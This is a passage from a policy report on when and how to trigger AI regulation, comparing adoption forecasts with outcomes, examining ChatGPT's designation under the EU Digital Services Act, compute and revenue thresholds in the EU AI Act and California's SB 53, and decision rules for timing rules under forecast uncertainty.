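| Median expert, US work hours assisted by AI | 4% in 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
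| *AI 2027*, overall pace of progress | The scenario's own pace | 65–75% of it | Too high |
| Median forecast, FrontierMath | 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |

### What opposite errors do to a trigger

Suppose a law had set one trigger at a billion weekly users of a chatbot and another at $90 billion of combined revenue, and an agency had used these forecasts to decide when to be ready. The user trigger would have fired more than seven months later than the agency expected, and the agency would have paid some staff to wait. The revenue trigger would have fired at least five months early. The second mistake is worse, because companies' legal duties would have begun before anyone could enforce them.

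No single correction would fix both forecasts. If an agency had noticed that the forecast for work hours was too low and raised all its other forecasts by 40%, its forecast for ChatGPT would have been 1.4 billion users, further from the actual number than the original forecast.

User numbers can't exceed the population, whereas revenue and work hours also rise when existing users do more. User numbers are therefore somewhat easier to bound, but they are a poor guide to the other two measures.

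Very short-term forecasts did well on at least one measure. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau they planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that. But six months is much shorter than the lead time of most laws.

### Fast spread, shallow use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI models from the later stages, in which companies build products, people learn to use them and organisations change how they work. With electricity, the last stage took decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous,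 because safety rules and caution slow adoption there however capable the models become.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* presents the main evidence on the other side, that ChatGPT spread faster than past trends implied. Epoch's researchers measured how long household technologies, from electricity onwards, took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of American homes. The time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years for technologies introduced around 1900 to about 17 for those introduced in 2000. The trend implies that a technology introduced in 2022, as ChatGPT was, would reach 10% in about eight years and 30% in ten and a half. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT's weekly users equalled 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

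The second estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI inferred the number of American users from the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website. Pew found that only 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT by the spring of 2025. If 30% of the whole population, including children, was using it weekly then, nearly everyone who had tried it would have to be a weekly user. Halving the estimate would still leave ChatGPT years ahead of the trend.

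The choice of starting date has a limited effect. Epoch AI considered counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which would add about two years. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, counts from each technology's first mass-market product and finds that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

A stronger objection is that the comparison equates unlike decisions. Adopting electricity meant wiring the house, and buying a computer in the 1980s was expensive. ChatGPT was free and needed only a device and a connection that most people already had. Its fast start as a free website is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or law firms will reorganise around it.

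The survey data support both sides, because one side is mostly describing how many people use AI and the other how much they depend on it. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. But fewer than 3% of all the tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%.

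A rough calculation from the FRED Blog's figures leads to the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of workers had used AI for work in the past week and AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours, which is about 15% of those workers' hours if they work average weeks. By the spring of 2026 the figures were 39.2% and 6.3%, or about 16%. Around three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from more people using AI, and the rest from higher average use per person. New users may use AI less at first and lower the average, so experienced users may have increased their use by more than this suggests.

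Revenue is the best evidence against slow diffusion, since customers don't pay $100 billion a year for something they barely use. But Allen points out that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, could alone justify the industry's investment. Revenue could keep exceeding forecasts for some time while most workplaces change slowly, and a revenue trigger could fire long before most people depended on AI.

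### A ceiling that new abilities can raise

The ceiling estimated by fitting a curve to the survey is unstable. The readings from the third quarter of 2024, the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are 44.6%, 51.9% and 57.9%, and the three-reading formula puts the ceiling at 73% of working-age adults. Using the readings from one quarter later in each case (46.3%, 54.5% and 61.8%) raises the ceiling to 84%. An analyst using this method would have predicted that a trigger at 80% would never fire, then three months later that it would. Sampling error alone could cause a shift like this, since the survey covers 5,000 people and has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

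Even a steady estimate would assume that the product stays the same, but AI has changed. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Over nine months, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be as important as the technology of a century, such as electricity, also rose from 38% to 53%.

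New abilities can raise the ceiling on the share of work hours in which people use AI by adding tasks it can help with. Suppose AI can help with tasks that fill 30% of work hours, and half of the workers who do them eventually use it. The ceiling is then 15%, which makes the experts' forecast of 18% in 2030 impossible. If new models double the share of hours AI can help with, the ceiling rises to 30%, and the forecast is only a little over half of that. Adoption data from before the new models arrived would not have shown this change.

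Researchers have tried to estimate the ceiling independently by scoring how far AI could help with each occupation's tasks. This resembles the 1920s estimate of household electricity use, in which engineers went through the known appliances one by one. Bick and colleagues found that such scores explain 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score. Predicted adoption among medical secretaries was 61%, but actual adoption was only 16.8%, probably because of privacy rules. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, actual adoption was 49%, roughly double the prediction.

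The example of medical secretaries supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because better models would not remove the privacy rules. Ordinary users may also benefit less from better models than we would expect from the test scores. In Epoch AI's poll, the most common use of AI was looking things up, which 58% of users did, and a model that solves research mathematics is not obviously much better for that. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, senior executives surveyed between May and July 2026 forecast that generative AI adoption would fall over the next three years in most of the seven countries covered, including the United States, Britain and Germany.

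### What counting users leaves out

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that the company counts as a user anyone who has sent ChatGPT a message in the past seven days, so one question about a recipe counts as much as a week of legal drafting. In April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million users and 20 million paying subscribers, so about 96% of users paid nothing and could leave without cancelling anything.

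Companies can also gain AI users by adding AI to products people already have. Meta reports a billion monthly users of its AI assistant, which is built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but Epoch AI doubts that all of them meant to use it. In Epoch AI's American poll, Meta's assistant was far behind ChatGPT. Google has also added an AI mode to its search engine. A threshold based on users could therefore be reached because a company put a button in a popular app, without any change in how much people depend on AI.

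Surveys can also undercount AI use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that they may miss AI embedded in other software, because people don't think of it as generative AI. Someone who depends on such a tool every day might still report that they don't use AI.

OpenAI offers evidence that use deepens with time. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the count of kinds of task is a running total, so it can only rise, and OpenAI left out anyone who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account. More persuasively, Bick and colleagues found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use at work could deepen even if the number of users levelled off.

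Work hours saved come closer to measuring dependence, since they estimate how much longer the same work would take without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* describes the method, in which workers imagine the previous week without the tools, so the estimate depends on their guesses. The estimate of 2.2% of all work hours saved is also an average, and reliance may be much greater in a few occupations, such as information security, where 85% of analysts use AI.

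## What AI laws count: users, computing power and revenue

The main laws that now apply to AI count a service's users, the calculations used to train a model, or the developer's revenue. Each number stands in for something legislators care about but can't measure directly. None of these laws measures how much people depend on AI.

| Law | Threshold | What the number stands in for | When the authorities can know it |
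|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | How many people a service can affect | After the service has spread |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 calculations in training | How capable a model is | Before release |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 calculations in training | How capable a model is | Before release |
| California's SB 53 | $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether a developer can afford heavier duties | After the year ends |

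Developers write training compute as a power of ten, so 10^26 calculations is ten times as many as 10^25.

### Users: ChatGPT and the 45 million rule

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. OpenAI publishes a figure for "ChatGPT search", its web search feature, which excludes people who only chat with the model. The table lists the figures OpenAI has declared. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

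| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users, millions | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 | 0.25 |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 | 4.1 |

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to face the strictest duties (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must assess the risks ChatGPT poses to things such as elections, children and public security, submit to independent audits, keep a public register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

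If growth was steady between the March and September figures, ChatGPT's six-month average passed 45 million in the first half of April 2025. Designation came between 16 and 17 months later. ChatGPT had too few users to meet the threshold before that April, but its growth does not explain the delay afterwards.

The Commission can move much faster when nobody disputes what a service is. Platforms had to publish their first user counts by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services 67 days later, on 25 April (Lacourt 2023, *DSA*). Shein's designation also took about two months. If two months is the normal time, the delay for ChatGPT divides as follows.

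| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a published figure above 45 million | April to 22 October 2025 | About 6 months |
| Normal time to designate a service | 22 October to late December 2025 | About 2 months |
| Extra time before designation | Late December 2025 to 31 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Time allowed for compliance | 31 August to the end of December 2026 | 4 months |

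The obvious reason for the eight extra months is the argument over whether a chatbot is a search engine. Under the Act, a search engine must let people search more or less the whole web, and may present the results in any format. ChatGPT writes answers instead of listing links, often without searching. In April 2023 a Commission official told Agence Europe that future AI legislation was more likely to cover such systems. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that "any format" includes a written answer, and that the Commission should look at what the service does for users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treated ChatGPT as a hybrid. According to The Next Web, calling it a platform would have created a different problem, because platform law protects companies that host other people's content, and a chatbot's answers are arguably its maker's own.

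But the legal argument can't easily account for all eight months. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that both the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the Act's general duties since 2024. Stieffatre (2026) reported in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* that a Commission source was already telling the press in February 2026 that ChatGPT was like a search engine, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, aimed to finish by the end of March. The decision came five months after that target. US threats of trade measures over the EU's digital rules may have made the Commission cautious during this time, though there is no evidence that they did. The dispute over definitions therefore delayed the decision by at most eight months.

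Even a rough forecast could have saved most of that time. By April 2025 OpenAI's declared average was 41.3 million, nearly four times the figure of five months earlier, so the next declaration was almost certain to pass 45 million. If the Commission had settled the classification over the following six months, it could have designated ChatGPT by the end of December 2025. The duties would then have applied from about the end of April 2026, before OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users in August. As with American digital television, officials left a question of definition open while the numbers were low, which delayed them once the numbers had risen.

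Estimating the ceiling on user numbers would have been harder and no more useful. The three-reading formula gives a ceiling of 167 million when applied to OpenAI's declarations for March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026. Six months later OpenAI declared 185.6 million, which was already above that estimate. Replacing the earliest figure with this one raises the estimate to 214 million. All of these figures are so far above 45 million that the error doesn't affect whether the trigger is met.

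If a service levels off near the threshold, a small error in its user count can determine whether it is designated. The Commission designated Roblox, a games platform, on the same day as ChatGPT, based on the 46.6 million users it declared, according to PPC Land (2026). A count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold. Companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method used. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, an adult video site, whose extra duties stopped four months later.

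Even a correct count of search users misses much of what people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million only a portion of its EU users, since the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. The Next Web cites a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations largely uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not. The Commission does gain powers to investigate "any related system" (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026), and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. That argument is untested, so a trigger described as covering ChatGPT may cover only part of it.

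Enforcement also takes time after designation. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At the same pace, a first fine for OpenAI would come in late summer 2028, more than three years after ChatGPT search passed the threshold.

### Computing power: a number known before release

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, according to Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer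 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

American policymakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses it.

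Legislators like to measure computing power because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, a budget and a plan, so a developer can estimate the total before it starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that outsiders can check the figure afterwards, and that the cost of computing power keeps small firms and universities out of the rules. A compute threshold can also apply before a model is released, whereas a user threshold can't apply until millions of people have the product. An earlier trigger would have saved the Commission the 16 months it spent on ChatGPT.

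Compute is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, which are in turn a rough proxy for the harm the model might do. More compute reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but its effect on practical abilities is much less regular. In tests of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, small versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 calculations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests score answers. Either way, a legislator can't tell from a compute threshold alone which abilities lie on either side of it.

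The relation also changes over time. Research cited in the same article estimates that better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. If so, matching a model trained with 10^25 calculations in 2023 took only a sixteenth as many in 2026, far below the EU's threshold.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of a capable model that a training threshold could miss. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working longer on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models like this gain ability from the computing power they use while answering, which a training threshold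 doesn't count.

They also list questions that a legislator must answer before anyone can count training compute, such as whether the total includes a run that failed and restarted, the work of another model that generated the training data, or learning that continues after release. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but the AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer could therefore be under the 10^25 threshold by the usual estimate and over it in law. The rival counts of cable subscribers in 2007 had the same weakness, and the companies again hold the best data.

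### How many models will pass the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives the most detailed forecast of how many models each threshold will cover. It uses data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

1. They projected all the computing power that the world will use for AI, growing at a median of 4.1 times a year. This combines a forecast of 3.4 times a year, to which they gave three-quarters of the weight, with the 6.3 times a year seen in the historical data.
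2. They assumed that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.
3. They estimated the largest model's share of each year's training compute at somewhere between 5% and 50%, then divided the rest using the past pattern, in which models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total.
4. They drew models at random from each size group until its compute ran out, counted those above each threshold, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

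The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90% range in brackets. The middle columns count all models released by the end of each year, while the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
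| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By the end of 2028, the top of each cumulative range is about three times the bottom. Suppose an agency can supervise 100 models. It would run out of capacity in 2026 at the top of the range, in 2027 on the median forecast, and in 2028 at the bottom. That two-year spread is long compared with the time it takes to hire and train specialists.

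Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had used data from those years to build the model and the ranges were wide. For 2023, the range was 36 to 128 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and the actual number was 54.

The forecast has only a short record so far. In April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its count above 10^25 had risen by six in two months, and at that pace it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its range. The lower end of the range, 32, looks too low, since two more releases would have reached it. Kumar and Manning already knew Epoch's April count when they published. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold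 a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which fits the 32 models that the median forecast adds during 2026. The figures for 2028 remain untested.

The forecasts also don't show how many models the EU will supervise. The database leaves out obscure models, which lowers the count, and a company that modifies somebody else's model might have duties of its own, which would add to the number supervised. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU, and it may not apply to image generators. The cumulative totals also include models that their developers may since have withdrawn.

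### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

The last column of the table stays at about 15 models a year because its threshold rises with the size of the largest training run. A fixed threshold covers more models each year because training runs across the field are growing.

As costs fall, a fixed computing threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. Cheaper computing lets more firms afford a training run of 10^25 calculations, so the EU's rule covers developers far behind the leaders. Better algorithms also let developers build models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind without reaching the threshold. The rule might then cover an ordinary model while missing a better one that was trained more efficiently.

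A moving threshold avoids the growing workload but stops covering models with older abilities. The largest training run has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a newcomer could train a model as large as today's largest 17 to 20 months from now without being covered. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a model, not of training it, but if the trend lasted, the same ability would be 40 to 70 times cheaper to use by then, and the threshold would stop applying just as the ability became available to almost anyone.

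Whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold makes more sense, because that danger doesn't shrink when a larger model appears. If the worry is that nobody yet understands what the newest models can do, the threshold should move with the leading models. But with a moving threshold, a single company's training run ten times larger than any before it would release every other developer from the rule, and the regulator would have to know the size of that run even if it took place in another country.

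The EU's threshold is fixed, but the Commission can change it without a new law, and Article 51 tells it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably over the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach leading abilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and be used alongside measures of ability. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, the Commission had not committed to revising the threshold.

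So the power to correct a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it promptly. The pressure from France and Germany also resembles the pressure on catch limits that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described in fisheries. Even if raising the threshold is technically justified, the governments asking for it would still have an economic reason to want it higher than the evidence supports.

### Revenue and spending

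California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish information about the model when releasing it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only companies that also had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous calendar year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

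The revenue threshold is meant to keep the heavier duties off smaller developers. Critics of SB 1047 had complained that cheaper computing would bring more and more firms over 10^26 operations, and its sponsors tried to address this by covering only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. A revenue threshold goes further because it is based on the company's ability to pay for compliance rather than its spending on one model.

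Revenue is easy to audit, and the largest developers earn so much that no forecast is needed to classify them. Anthropic's $65 billion a year is 130 times the $500 million threshold. Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, so if a legislator used them to set a much higher threshold, companies would probably cross it earlier than forecast. The uncertain cases are young firms growing very fast, and the law covers them late. A developer that earned $60 million one year and $600 million the next would not count as a large developer until the third year.

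The revenue measure also misses any laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. Its models could be as dangerous as those of a company with customers, but under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties. Because the law's heavier duties depend on both computing power and revenue, it can go wrong as the American digital television rule did, where nothing happened until the slower of two conditions was met.

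Ball and Ramakrishnan would count spending instead. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This covers a laboratory with no sales, and including planned spending lets a company's duties begin before it has spent the money. They argue that the list of leading companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States, changes far more slowly than the models do, so legislators would seldom need to revise the threshold. Rules for a whole company can also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor protection of trade secrets or a dishonest employee.

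Their alternative, a spending threshold, still needs definitions. A large technology company would have to separate its advanced AI research from its other work, and would have a reason to understate it. The sample wording also refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute for years. And the threshold would not help with a model that a small team builds cheaply and releases for anyone to download. Once copies exist on thousands of computers, regulating a company no longer controls them, as the American government found with encryption.

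### Thresholds as filters

Even if users, computing power and revenue are all poor measures of danger, a law can still use one of them to decide who gets a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that crossing a compute threshold should lead to reports and tests, which then show whether a model needs stricter treatment, and that authorities should update the threshold as technology changes. A threshold of 10^25 operations that caught 50 harmless models would be indefensible if crossing it meant a ban, but if it means an evaluation that a careful developer would have done anyway, the same error takes some money and staff time.

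Many experts seem to accept that distinction. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and campaign groups to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The table gives average scores for some of the statements.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
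| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Developers who cross a compute threshold should do more risk assessment | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
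| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of the survey's statements, the experts disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. The averages also suggest that they favored the proposed steps after a developer crosses a compute threshold more than having the threshold itself. The survey used "future-proof" to mean that authorities should update thresholds often, which the Commission has so far found difficult.

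Private-sector respondents were less supportive than the rest of using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny, averaging −0.17 against 0.79. Scrutiny would burden companies, so these doubts may reflect self-interest as well as expertise. But only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private firms, perhaps 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The survey has other limits. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. The survey also ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, within weeks of o1's release, so most respondents had little time to consider how models that gain ability after training would affect a training threshold. Experts asked today might well be more sceptical. Of the 45 people who responded to a separate public consultation, 25 called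 compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen suggested looking at how a developer deploys a system and how many people it reaches, which is closer to what the Digital Services Act does.

A filter that catches too much causes less trouble than one that misses something. A developer just under the threshold may face no scrutiny, and a company that knows the number can design its training to stay below it. Part of the governor's case for vetoing SB 1047 was that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Catching too much is still a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that governments have few people who understand these systems, so time spent on ordinary models leaves less for dangerous ones.

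Legislators could base triggers on dangerous abilities instead of proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing their models, since a company that never checks whether its model can deceive people would never have to report that it can. Triggers based on compute, users or revenue avoid this problem because a company needs to know all three to run its business.

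The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can also designate a model that the filter misses as a systemic risk on the basis of its abilities, according to the Commission's spokesman. This seems necessary, because no fixed number will keep up with better algorithms, but it makes the timing depend on officials again. The Commission took more than ten months to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was, even though its published user number was almost three times the threshold. Deciding how dangerous a model is, with no number to start from, will probably take at least as long.

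## How error bars should change the moment of action

Legislators can allow for delays like the Commission's by setting the threshold below the highest level of adoption at which control would still work, so that the rule is in force before adoption reaches that level. How far below depends on how fast adoption grows, how long the rule takes to make and how wrong the forecast might be.

### The lead-time rule

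Let s be adoption as a share of its ceiling. On a logistic curve the quantity ln(s/(1 − s)), which statisticians call the logit of s, rises by the growth rate, k, each year. It is zero when adoption is at half the ceiling and negative before that. During the lead time it gains k × lead time, so the trigger has to sit that far below the latest acceptable level:

logit(trigger share) = logit(latest acceptable share) − k × lead time

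Suppose control comes too late once adoption passes 50% of the ceiling, and a rule takes three years to make. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the logit of adoption rises by 1.8 in that time, so the trigger should be set at a logit of −1.8, which is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 14% of the ceiling. At a growth rate of 0.3 the trigger would be 29%, and at 0.9 it would be 6%.

Real growth rates vary by about that much. Electricity spread through American homes in the 1920s at roughly 0.15 a year, and Americans took up the internet in the late 1990s at roughly 0.41, assuming ceilings of 100% and 95%. The same three-year lead time would have required a trigger at 39% of the ceiling for electricity and 23% for the internet.

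The growth rate and the lead time appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling either lowers the trigger by the same amount. Lead time is the period between the day adoption crosses the trigger and the day the duties become binding. For ChatGPT, this took about 20 months even though the law already existed.

Uncertainty about the ceiling widens the range of possible triggers by an amount that depends on how the authorities define "too late". The table gives triggers as a share of households, with a three-year lead time.

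| Growth rate a year | Too late at 20% of households, ceiling 40% | Too late at 45% of households, ceiling 90% | Too late at 20% of households, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.6% | 26.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.6 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

If "too late" means half the ceiling, an analyst who doesn't know whether the ceiling is 40% or 90% has to choose between the first two columns. Because the growth rate is also uncertain, the trigger could be anywhere from 2.5% to 26% of households. If "too late" means 20% of households, the choice is between the first and last columns, whose triggers are much closer together. Even with no ceiling, the triggers would be 8.1%, 3.3% and 1.3%.

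Authorities should state the limit as a number of people or households wherever the harm allows it. They then mainly need to know the growth rate, which they can estimate from early data much better than the ceiling. If they instead set the limit at half the ceiling, adoption would seem to have just reached it almost every year, because early fits tend to put the ceiling at twice the current level.

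### When a year late costs more than a year early

The date when adoption will reach the critical level is uncertain, and a rule should take effect at the median forecast date only if being a year late does as much harm as being a year early. If being late does nine times as much harm, the rule should take effect at the 10th percentile instead. Postponing the rule by a day avoids a day of unnecessary regulation if adoption has not yet reached the critical level, but adds a day of missing regulation, which does nine times the harm, if it has. The harm avoided and the harm added are equal on average when there is a one in ten chance that adoption has reached that level.

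In general, the right percentile of the forecast at which to act is 1/(1 + R), where R is the loss from acting a year late divided by the loss from acting a year early. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers without knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose again that the hypothetical technology has a critical level of 30% of households and that a rule takes four years to make. The median forecast for reaching that level is 1 January 2034, and the forecast errors follow a normal distribution. The table shows the date by which the authorities must decide, for two sizes of error.

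| Cost of a year late, in years early | Percentile to aim for | Decide by, if the standard deviation is 2 years | Decide by, if it is 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75th | May 2031 | September 2032 |
| 1 | 50th | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| 3 | 25th | August 2028 | April 2027 |
| 9 | 10th | June 2027 | November 2024 |
| 19 | 5th | September 2026 | June 2023 |

Errors of this size are realistic. In the best back-tests, forecasts of the level of adoption were typically accurate to within a factor of two. Far below the ceiling, an error of a factor of two equals a timing error of one doubling time, which is 2.3 years at a growth rate of 0.3 and 1.2 years at 0.6. If half of all forecasts have a timing error no larger than that, the standard deviation is 3.4 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

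If acting too early and acting too late are equally bad, the error bar makes no difference to the date. A wider error bar means acting earlier if lateness is worse, and waiting longer if haste is worse. People who say the forecasts are too uncertain to justify acting yet are therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that premature regulation is the worse mistake. In three of the cells, the deadline had already passed by December 2026. Authorities in those cases can only act at once and try to shorten the lead time.

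Disagreements are usually about the cost ratio. A company facing the rule will tend to say that acting late costs little, and people worried about the harm will say that it costs a great deal. If they agree on the cost of acting a year early and dispute only the cost of acting a year late, we can compare the average cost of each decision date under either view. The next table does this for a standard deviation of two years, using the cost of one year of early regulation as the unit.

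| Decide by | Average cost if a year late costs 1 | Average cost if a year late costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| August 2028 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| June 2027 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Deciding by January 2030 is best if the costs are equal, but very expensive if they aren't. August 2028 is close to the best date in both cases, so an authority that can't settle which one applies can reasonably choose a date like this.

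The rule assumes that each extra year of delay adds the same cost, but if control becomes impossible at the critical level, the loss comes all at once. In that case, the authorities should put the regulation in force when the yearly chance of crossing that level equals the cost of one year of early regulation divided by the loss. If the loss equals the cost of 20 years of early regulation, that chance is 5%, which the two-year forecast reaches around August 2030. The decision would have been due in August 2026.

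### Arguments for waiting and for acting early

All these calculations treat the forecast as fixed. In practice, waiting brings information, and economists have built models to weigh that information against the damage done in the meantime. The economists' advice depends heavily on what they assume people can undo.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument for caution in 1974. They considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later. Development is permanent, and better information will arrive before the later choice. Even a risk-neutral planner should develop less now than expected values suggest, because leaving land undeveloped keeps both choices open. They assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

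Regulation can be hard to undo too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, published 2000) models a pollutant that builds up and decays slowly. The regulator can permanently end all emissions, at a cost that can't be recovered. The harm each ton does is known today but changes unpredictably over time. In the paper's worked example, ending emissions costs $2 billion, and a ton of pollutant does $20 of harm a year, a figure that fluctuates by about 20% a year.

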